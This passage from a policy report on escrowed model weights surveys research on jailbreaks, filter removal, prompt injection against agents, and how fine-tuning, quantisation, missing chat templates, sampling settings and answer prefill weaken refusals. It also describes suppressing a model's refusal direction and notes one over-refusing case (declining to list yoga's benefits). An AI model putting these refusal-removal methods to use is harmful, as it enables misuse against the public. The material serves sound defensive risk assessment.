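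Those prompts were mostly easy for a filter to recognise. The 17 that got through included only two of the 520 blunt requests in a set called AdvBench, but 15 of 200 subtler ones. A beneficiary that tested its filter only on AdvBench would think the filter was nearly perfect.

A larger set of filters did less well on a different test. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built filters around Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another small open-weight model. On its own, the model blocked 69% of 200 harmful prompts. With filters on requests and answers, the system blocked 88%, but the share of harmless prompts it allowed fell from 98.5% to 89.5%. In terms of the formula, the model would have answered 31% of the harmful prompts and the filters missed about 39% of those, so 12% of the harmful prompts got through.

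Zhou and colleagues also tested 400 prompts from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, removing the input and output checks separately and together. With both checks in place, 0.25% of attacks succeeded. Removing only the output check left the rate at 0.25%, removing only the input check raised it to 6.75%, and removing both raised it to 16.5%.

When the input check was missing, the output check stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With the input check in place, only one attack in 400 got through to the output check, which missed it. The two checks mostly caught the same requests, so adding their separate effects would overstate their combined protection. One remaining attack is also too few to show how much the output check adds to the input check.

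Beneficiaries can build systems like these themselves from published parts, and both experiments suggest that doing so would prevent a good deal of harm, but the result depends on how the parts are put together. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, the input check still made and recorded its decisions but the system no longer acted on them. The system then stopped 54% of harmful requests, down from 81.5%. A deposit with a working classifier could fail in the same way if the code connecting it to the rest of the system were missing. In the earlier comparison, a model with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a ready-made set of controls, blocked only 52% of harmful prompts, fewer than the same model blocked without it. The beneficiary therefore needs to test the whole system, including the model.

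### What the filters need behind them

If the deposit leaves out the fallback model, Fable's filters can still block dangerous requests, but users get no answer when they do. This would affect the hospital most in subjects such as toxicology, where Fable 5 still fell back after the August update. A doctor asking about an overdose might get no answer, and the hospital would soon be tempted to loosen the threshold or switch the filter off.

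The obvious remedy is to deposit the fallback models too, which for Fable are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The hospital would then have to store and run three large models. It could substitute a cheaper open-weight model, but then Anthropic's finding that Fable gives no gain over Opus 4.8 would no longer apply to its system. The help users got with blocked requests would depend on what information the substitute could provide and how readily it refused.

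A filter that sends dangerous requests to a weaker fallback model reduces the possible damage, but the fallback model may still help with them, so it needs protection of its own. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

Some customers could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a different model for escrow. Developers put their strongest filters on the subjects where the model is most dangerous, so losing the filters matters most for offensive cybersecurity and advanced biology, and much less for writing discharge letters. A hospital that doesn't need Fable's hacking ability could ask for a less capable model, and a release would then give it less of that ability. Some risk would remain, since even Opus 5 wrote 131 working Firefox exploits.

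## Independent tests of open-weight models run without filters

Most of the evidence on Fable and Mythos comes from Anthropic or testers it chose, because few outsiders can run those models without the filters. Outsiders can test open-weight models without filters, in much the same state as a beneficiary would receive a model from escrow.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate the risk that a developer can't take back a faulty open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

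Casper and colleagues also point out that anyone who has the weights can easily disable a filter published with them. The most useful tests for an escrow customer therefore run the model without filters.

### AIR-BENCH Live

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models on 335 kinds of risk taken from government and company policies. Each model received two harmful requests for each risk, one plain and one altered with a simple jailbreak technique. Every request came in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, making 2,680 prompts per model. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. The safety score is the average grade.

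| Model | Weights | Safety score | Score on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 1.00 (all prompts blocked) | 1.00 (all prompts blocked) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 1.00 (all prompts blocked) | 1.00 (all prompts blocked) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 0.60 | 0.67 |
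| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Open | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large | Open | 0.17 | 0.21 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because moderation at the API blocked all 2,680 prompts before they reached either model. The benchmark therefore did not test the models' weights, and it provides no evidence of how they would behave after an escrow release.

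The moderation blocked everything, which is odd because the prompts include requests about cheating in coursework, and the classifiers that Anthropic describes for Fable cover only a few dangerous subjects. Perhaps the companies' systems reacted to the test traffic as a whole instead of judging each prompt. Naphade didn't measure how often the moderation blocks harmless requests, so the moderation may also just block far too much.

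Among the models that Naphade could judge on their own answers, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model from Anthropic, did best by a wide margin. The other four closed models scored between 0.53 and 0.72, and six of the seven open-weight models scored between 0.48 and 0.64, so the open-weight scores probably don't badly underestimate how safe an escrow customer's model would be. How safe the weights are seems to depend more on who trained them than on whether the developer publishes them.

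A model that gave an evasive answer to every request would score 0.50, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model refused 60% of them. Some low scores are also no cause for concern. Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 both scored 0.00 on advice in heavily regulated industries, but a hospital wants a model that gives such advice. The scores on suicide and self-harm matter more to a hospital, and there Llama 3 8B, an old and small model, did better than every other open-weight model.

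Scores can also vary with the language of the request. Llama 3 8B scored 0.61 in English and 0.53 over all four languages. English makes up a quarter of the prompts, so the model's average in the other three languages must be about (4 × 0.53 − 0.61) / 3 = 0.50. By the same calculation, Qwen3-235B drops from 0.67 in English to about 0.58 in the others. Llama 3.3 70B didn't drop, and the two DeepSeek models did slightly better outside English. A hospital in Lyon would have to run its own tests in French.

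Naphade also ran the English prompts from the benchmark's 2024 version with the same grader. Kimi K2 scored 0.81 on the old prompts and 0.62 on the new ones, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49. The average drop across all 14 models was only 0.06, however. The new prompts are more realistic, and the old ones had been public long enough for developers to have trained on them. If an escrow contract promised a minimum score on a named public benchmark, a model could meet it and still do much worse on new requests.

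### Plain requests and jailbreaks

The AIR-BENCH Live score averages plain and altered requests, but recent open-weight models respond very differently to the two when the jailbreak is effective. In *Security Stress Test*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject.

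Somebody had posted one of those jailbreaks on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests and up to 99.4% of jailbroken ones.

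Earlier models had the same weakness. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an updated version, R1-0528, later that year. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

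These results suggest that the weights alone can stop someone who asks bluntly for something terrible, but not someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet. The rate for plain requests is probably the better guide if only the hospital's doctors can use the model, but if the hospital puts it on its public website, it should plan for the jailbreak rate because it can't rely on every visitor to be honest. A jailbreak that works on the released weights will keep working for as long as the hospital runs them unchanged and unfiltered.

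However, some models still refuse harmful requests when run without filters. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. It made 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

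This is the most encouraging result for an escrow customer, because CAISI ran the model much as a beneficiary would. But the test used only 30 requests, and even a model that refused all of them could have a true compliance rate of nearly 10%. The test also used only public jailbreaks, while a serious attacker would develop one for the particular model. On biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did with their filters on, though less often than the other Chinese models.

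CAISI isn't a neutral judge of Chinese models. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which presented the DeepSeek tests as a comparison of American AI with an adversary's. But Chinese evaluators also found problems. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then called Zhipu). According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT put nine of them in its medium-risk category and only four in lower-risk ones.

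### Dangerous tasks in neutral wording

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model must turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working exploit. The model could use up to 300 messages on each task, and it never refused. Like Mythos 5.1 in the Firefox test, it did the technical work of an attack when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose.

This probably explains why two tests of GLM-5.2, which used different kinds of request, appear to contradict each other. The non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Taken alone, that result would suggest that GLM-5.2 has hardly any safety training, while CAISI's 30 requests make it look fairly well protected.

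Kimi K3 behaved similarly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on ExploitBench and on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either. It completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average and all 32 in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

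It would be easy to conclude that closed models are much safer here. Claude Opus 4.7 refused SaferAI's hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. But when CAISI wanted to measure what closed models could do, it used versions with the external safeguards off and the safety training still in place, which is close to what a beneficiary would receive. These are their scores on ExploitBench, where the percentage is the share of possible steps towards a full exploit that the model achieved:

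| Model | External safeguards | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | None | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Off | 57.2% |

Safety training may have made the closed models refuse some of the tasks, but they still did much of the work, so most of the difference in refusals on this kind of task seems to come from the filters. Without filters, the closed models would be more dangerous than GLM-5.2 because they are better at writing exploits. The same is true of the simulated network attack, in which the most capable American models, also with their external safeguards off, completed an average of 28.5 steps.

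If a ministry runs the weights as an agent, an attacker may hide instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. A year earlier, agents built on DeepSeek R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as those built on leading American models. The ministry would therefore have reason to choose a model that resists these attacks.

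### Hosted services, prompt sets and graders

Many published tests of open-weight models don't measure the bare weights. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, so testers often pay to use the developer's service. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API. The UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights, and the hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run. *AIR-BENCH Live* doesn't state where its open-weight models ran.

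A hosted service may add a filter or a system prompt that the tester can't see, so a good result there is less informative about the bare weights than a bad one. DeepSeek's service refused every plain request in the V4 Pro test, but a filter may have caused some of those refusals, and a self-hosted copy might do worse. A jailbreak succeeded 98% of the time on the same service, getting past both the model's own refusals and any filter. Removing the filter would be very unlikely to make the attack harder, so the jailbreak result carries over to a self-hosted copy.

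CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 by running the downloaded weights itself. It warned that the developers' own APIs might give different results. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI also ran the weights locally in its 2025 tests. That can only be true of the open-weight models in those tests, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4.

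Comparisons between open and closed models therefore tend to compare bare weights with a complete product. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) does this on purpose, to simulate what a motivated attacker would meet today. It runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers and closed models through their makers' own services. A customer choosing between two services can use such a ranking, but an escrow customer can't, because a release would put the closed model in the same position as the open-weight ones.

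The same model on the same service can score very differently on different sets of prompts. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from the firm Superagent, also tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's API. The model refused only 70.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, whereas Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine had found that it refused all of theirs. Their requests concerned weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, which developers train models hardest to refuse, while HarmBench covers a wider range of harms.

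The Ubicloud study then used an AI attacker based on GLM-5.2, which invented new attacks on each model and changed its approach when one failed. Some attacks built up over several turns. On the standard tests of refusal and jailbreaks, Kimi K2.6 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had scored nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.8. Out of 24 new attacks of the same two kinds on each model, 2 worked on Opus 4.8, 10 on Nemotron, 11 on Kimi and 18 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because the samples are tiny and the attacks differed between models, only the large gap between Opus 4.8 and the others means much.

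The study suggests, as an interpretation, that Anthropic's filters account for most of that gap. This doesn't fit well with the study's scoring rule, which gives a model no credit when its provider blocks a prompt. If the testers applied the rule consistently, more of Claude's lead must come from its weights than the study suggests, and that part of the lead would remain if an escrow holder ran the model without the filters.

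Grading is another source of error. A test with thousands of answers needs an automatic grader, and the grader makes mistakes. Suppose p is the true share of requests that the model helps with, m is the share of harmful answers that the grader misses, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. Then

measured rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

If a model complies with 0.3% of plain requests, a grader that misses no compliance (m = 0) but counts 1% of refusals as compliance (f = 1%) will report about 1.3%, more than four times the true rate. Very low rates are therefore much less certain than they look. The very high jailbreak rates are more reliable, because a grader would have to be wrong nearly every time to report 99% for a model that was refusing.

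A grader can also count a useless answer as compliant. CAISI checked for this by measuring how much relevant detail each answer contained, and found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers worse. V4 Pro, however, kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding after Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine jailbroke it.

Graders may also miss harm. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Ubicloud study found cases where a model worked through the forbidden material in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. A grader that reads only the answer counts this as a safe refusal. A beneficiary controls whether users can see the reasoning, so the hospital should hide it from patients and restrict access to any logs that contain it.

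### From open weights to escrowed ones

An escrowed closed model might be safer than these open-weight models. Its developer may have spent more on safety training, as Anthropic apparently did with Haiku 4.5. Fable 5.1 also handled most single harmful requests well without a system prompt or filters.

The opposite is also possible, because a developer that publishes its weights knows that users can remove any safeguard outside them, and so has a reason to build the protection into the weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. A developer that keeps its weights private can leave that ability in them and rely on classifiers to block its use, as Anthropic does with Fable.

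Open-weight developers also rely partly on controls outside the weights. Z.ai announced that it would reserve the most sensitive exploit features of GLM-5.3 for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. This closely resembles Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos, and it works only where Z.ai controls access.

Closed models also differ greatly from one another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four of them reliably with their developers' safeguards in place. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. If the models were released from escrow without those safeguards, a Grok 4.5 customer would therefore lose little protection against a determined attacker,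 but a Fable 5 customer could lose a great deal. The Fable 5 customer might not expect this, having chosen a model that resisted attack.

How well tests of open-weight models predict an escrowed model's behavior depends on the kind of request. The best recent open-weight and closed models both refuse nearly all plain harmful requests in the most dangerous subjects, so a model released from escrow by a careful developer will probably do so too. But most good jailbreaks will probably work on it. The closest direct evidence from a closed model is that most of Anthropic's test jailbreaks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its classifiers. That model is two years old, and the Ubicloud result for Opus 4.8 suggests that newer models may resist jailbreaks better.

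When a technical request shows no sign of bad intent, neither open-weight nor closed models reliably refuse it. Closed models are more capable, so open-weight results understate the harm a closed model could do.

CAISI could reduce the uncertainty about jailbreaks with little extra work. It has already run Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external safeguards off to measure their abilities, but it measured refusals with the safeguards on. Running its 30 malicious requests and 30 jailbreaks on the versions without safeguards would show how much of the closed models' resistance comes from their weights.

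## Experiments that change the weights

The open-weight tests measured models as their developers published them, but a beneficiary is unlikely to leave the weights unchanged. The hospital may train its copy further on its own discharge letters, compress it to fit cheaper hardware, and run it on software that the developer never used. Each change can alter how often the model refuses a harmful request, even though the engineers mean no harm and the letters may read as well as before.

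Researchers have tried all of these changes on open-weight models, mostly small ones with fewer than ten billion weights. The effects on a frontier model might be weaker or different, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how severe the problems would be.

### Where refusal sits

A language model computes a long list of activations at every layer as it reads a request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models. The difference between these averages is called a direction, and in each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. When they suppressed it, the models answered most harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. When they strengthened it, the models also refused harmless requests,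 and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025 that complicate this account. Many directions can control refusal in the same model, and a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

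In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also studied other kinds of refusal, such as those of a model that lacks the necessary information or ability. They computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. The typical similarity between two directions was only 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. So the 2024 lesson that refusal behaves much like a single dial still holds in practice.

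With the safety direction suppressed, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A hospital might therefore not notice that its model had lost its safety refusals, because the model could still decline tasks it can't do, such as booking an appointment.

### Shallow safety training

Refusal also depends heavily on the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the version of the model from before safety training had its answers started with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. This opening made the model look almost safe because ordinary text that begins with an apology seldom goes on to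 give instructions.

Safety training can exploit this shortcut. It can teach the model to open with a refusal and change little else, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. To measure it, they compared the safety-trained model with the original at each position in an answer:

D(k) = Σ p(w) × ln( p(w) / q(w) )

Here p(w) is the probability the safety-trained model gives word w at position k, q(w) is the probability the original model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible words. The result, called the KL divergence, is zero if training didn't change the probabilities at that position.

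Suppose an answer can begin only with "I" (as in "I cannot") or "Sure". The original model gives these words probabilities of 30% and 70%, and the safety-trained model gives them 98% and 2%, so the divergence is about 1.09. Suppose only two words are possible at a later point too, and the original model gives one of them 50% while the safety-trained model gives it 52%. The divergence there is about 0.0008. Qi and colleagues calculated the divergence for 330 harmful answers, using Llama 2 and Gemma, and found it was far higher for the first few words than for the rest.

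Once a model has begun its answer without refusing, its training does little to stop it from continuing with something harmful. The safety-trained models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% when a harmful answer had already begun. This happens because people who write examples of good behaviour for training hardly ever write an answer that starts to help with something harmful and then stops.

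Llama 2 answered at once, whereas many current models write out their reasoning first. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that this reasoning seldom leads a model to reconsider. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open reasoning models at the first word of their reasoning. The classifier was 76% to 88% accurate at predicting whether the model would finally refuse or comply, compared with 50% for guessing. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

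*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in reasoning models that score badly on safety tests, an internal refusal signal dropped sharply just before the final answer, while better-trained models such as Phi and Qwen3 showed little or no drop. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but presents a way of training a model to assess the request before it answers. The training then mainly affects this assessment instead of the opening words of the answer.

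When safety training is shallow, a small change made by a beneficiary can have a large effect. An engineer can make the model less safe just by shifting the odds on the first few words of its response, without damaging its knowledge of right and wrong.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, is the obvious way to teach a model the hospital's house style. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small chat models on a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They also tried distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. A beneficiary might do this to get a model cheaper to run.

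The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, according to automatic graders.

| Model | Test set | Before | After fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
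| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Fine-tuning made every figure worse, although the examples contained nothing harmful. The size of the change varied so much between tests that relying on one test could easily mislead. For example, Gemma's failures more than tripled on SORRY-Bench but hardly changed on HarmBench.

Budathoki and colleagues suspected the format of the examples. Chat models use special markers around each message, and the fine-tuning examples in the table included them. Fine-tuning without the markers left Llama and Qwen almost unchanged on HarmBench. But removing the markers isn't a dependable fix. Gemma did worse on HarmBench without them (20.4%) than with them, and distillation without them still took Llama to 29.8%. The models also learned less of the skill the training was meant to teach.

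Other experiments confirm that harmless data can do this. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially reduced safety, though less than harmful data did. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. The hospital's letters contain no toxic content, so screening them for it can't protect the hospital.

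The most extreme result comes from models that process speech. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers selected the recordings by a measure of proximity rather than at random, so the top figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary customer should expect. The fine-tuned models could still detect harmful requests even though they refused fewer of them, as one would expect if a model stores recognition and refusal separately.

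There are ways to reduce the safety lost in fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues preserved more of a model's safety by limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first few words of an answer. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the refusal direction from the original model back into the fine-tuned one. That requires the original weights, so the hospital should keep an untouched copy of whatever the escrow agent delivers. The hospital could also avoid the problem by putting a few sample letters in the system prompt instead of fine-tuning.

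### Compression

Large models need a lot of expensive memory, and quantisation reduces the amount by storing each weight less precisely. In a 4-bit version, each weight takes one of only sixteen values, and the file is about a quarter of its original size. The compressed model usually performs nearly as well as the original, which can lead engineers to assume that it is nearly as safe.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested that assumption on 51 builds of six small models, where a build is one model in one format. Eleven builds used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In seven of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. The refusal rate of the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B fell by 68 points while its text quality score rose, so a check of quality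 alone would have missed the loss.

Other formats did much less damage. In GGUF, a format common on personal computers, builds with five or more bits per weight changed the refusal rate by no more than about three points in either direction, according to the main grader. Mistral 7B, one of the larger models tested, also lost less under AWQ and GPTQ (16 and 12 points) than the 1B Llama did. Much larger models might also lose less, but six models are too few to establish a trend.

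A hospital's choice of model may affect safety more than compression does. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on harmful medical requests. At full precision, their refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%. Compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered its refusal rate from 37.3% to 30.7%. That model also kept its accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions better than the others did, so accuracy was again a poor guide to safety.

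Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.2 3B and to a 4-bit build of it. The calculation compares the two builds prompt by prompt:

shift = (prompts that only the compressed model answered − prompts that only the original answered) / all prompts

Of the 400 requests, the compressed model alone answered 13 and the original alone answered 54. The share answered therefore fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, or about 10 percentage points. The compressed model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its judgement had not improved.

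Qwen 2.5 3B changed in the opposite direction in a different test. Kaya started each answer with a few compliant words and recorded whether the model went on to give harmful content. The rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after compression. Kaya also read a sample of the answers, which suggested a larger rise of about 19 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33 points. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no clear change in either test.

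Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding errors moved the models by a few points in either direction and averaged close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the effect. So the result depends on exactly how each weight rounded, and nobody can predict it from the number of bits.

Kadadekar's two 4-bit builds of Llama 3.2 3B had refusal rates more than 20 points below the original's, whereas Kaya's refused more often than the original. The two studies used different rounding methods and prompts, so their results don't contradict each other. But they show that "the 4-bit version" is too vague a description for a contract, which is another reason to identify the deposited files by fingerprint.

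A beneficiary that must compress the model would be wise to stop at 8 bits if it can. In both studies, 8-bit builds refused at nearly the same rate as the originals. But Kaya found that 8-bit compression changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, about equally in both directions. If the hospital tries ten requests and the compressed model answers one that the original refused, the hospital has learned very little. With 400 prompts, Kaya's margin of error was about four percentage points either way.

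Kadadekar also offers a first check that takes less work. Builds that had lost refusals also tended to lose their standard refusal openings and begin their answers in more varied ways. A score based on these changes flagged all ten problem builds and rated about two-thirds of the others as low risk. Kadadekar set the threshold on those same builds, so another beneficiary would have to recalibrate it. The score can only show which builds need a proper safety test first.

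### The chat template

A model receives a conversation as one continuous text. The chat template adds markers that show where the user's message starts and ends and where the model's answer should begin. When a customer uses an API, the developer's servers normally add these markers. The hospital's engineers may never have seen the markers, and after a release the engineers would have to add the right ones themselves.

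The markers also matter for safety. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harmfulness is strongest at the marker that opens its own turn. Without that marker, the model may not use what it learned in training.

Budathoki and colleagues tested the original versions of their three models with and without the template. On HarmBench, leaving it out raised the rate of harmful answers from 12.2% to 35.4% for Llama, from 17.7% to 33.9% for Qwen and from 11.6% to 17.8% for Gemma. This formatting mistake raised each model's rate more than fine-tuning on 15,000 examples did.

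Two mistakes together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. On SORRY-Bench, distillation alone raised Gemma's failure rate by 35 percentage points, a missing template alone raised it by 4, and the two together raised it by 55, to 71.5%. A partly correct template can also be worse than none. Qwen answered 32.1% of HarmBench requests harmfully with no template, but 48.8% when the template lacked only the user and assistant labels.

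*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a model that reasons before it answers. In one test, Qwen3-4B responded safely to 93.0% of requests with its template and 65.2% without it. Two models distilled from DeepSeek R1 barely changed on average, but they had less safety to lose because they handled only 46% and 61% of harmful requests safely to begin with.

When Liu and colleagues gave the weaker of these two models ordinary safety training, its score on the same test rose from 35.1% to 99.0% with the template, but only from 34.5% to 77.7% without it. Part of what the model had learned was to refuse when the markers were present. A developer can reduce this dependence. When Liu and colleagues hid the template during part of the training and made other changes, the average gap between scores with and without the template shrank from 12.8 points to 3.6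 over three tests.

Most of these losses are easy to prevent in an escrow release, because the template is a short piece of text that the developer can deposit with the weights. The agent should then check that the text reaching the model matches, marker by marker, what the developer's own servers send. Confirming that the model loads and answers isn't enough, because a model with a faulty template may do both.

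### Serving software

There is less direct evidence on the software that runs the model. When the software and weights were unchanged and the software always chose the most probable next word, Kaya got identical text in all 100 repeated answers from each of two models. So a beneficiary that reproduces the developer's set-up exactly is unlikely to get different answers by chance.

Kaya also compared builds for two programs, mlx-lm and llama.cpp, both at about five bits per weight. After a compliant opening, the mlx-lm build of Qwen 2.5 3B gave harmful content 4.1 points more often than the original, while the llama.cpp build showed no shift. The two programs also round the weights differently, so the difference may come entirely from the rounding rather than the software that runs the model. A fair test would run the same file on both programs, or send the same prompts to several companies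 that host one open model at full precision.

Serving software also controls how the model picks each word. Many services choose partly at random to make the text less repetitive. If the safety training is shallow, a random choice will occasionally start the answer with something other than a refusal, and the model may continue from that opening. Qi and colleagues note that an attacker who varies these settings and tries often enough has a considerable chance of getting a harmful answer. The hospital should therefore copy the developer's settings and test each harmful request several times.

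Some software lets a caller write the first words of the model's answer. Programmers use this to get output in a fixed format, but it bypasses the words that safety training affects most. The hospital should switch this feature off on any service open to patients.

The patient conversations that the hospital graded through the API before the release would be the best check on all of this. Its engineers could rerun them after each change to the weights, template or software, and have the clinicians grade the new answers the same way. They should add several hundred harmful requests, because a model could keep responding kindly to distressed patients and still become much easier to misuse.

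### Refusing and not knowing

The changes described so far weaken refusals by accident, but anyone who holds the weights of a current open-weight model can also remove its refusals deliberately and cheaply. A developer can't prevent this without locking the weights to approved hardware, but it can try to make the refusals harder to remove or to ensure that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious may still be able to, and a marker missing from the template could be enough to make it answer. Safety is much more likely to last in escrow if the model never learned the answer, because then the model can't give it, however the beneficiary runs the weights.

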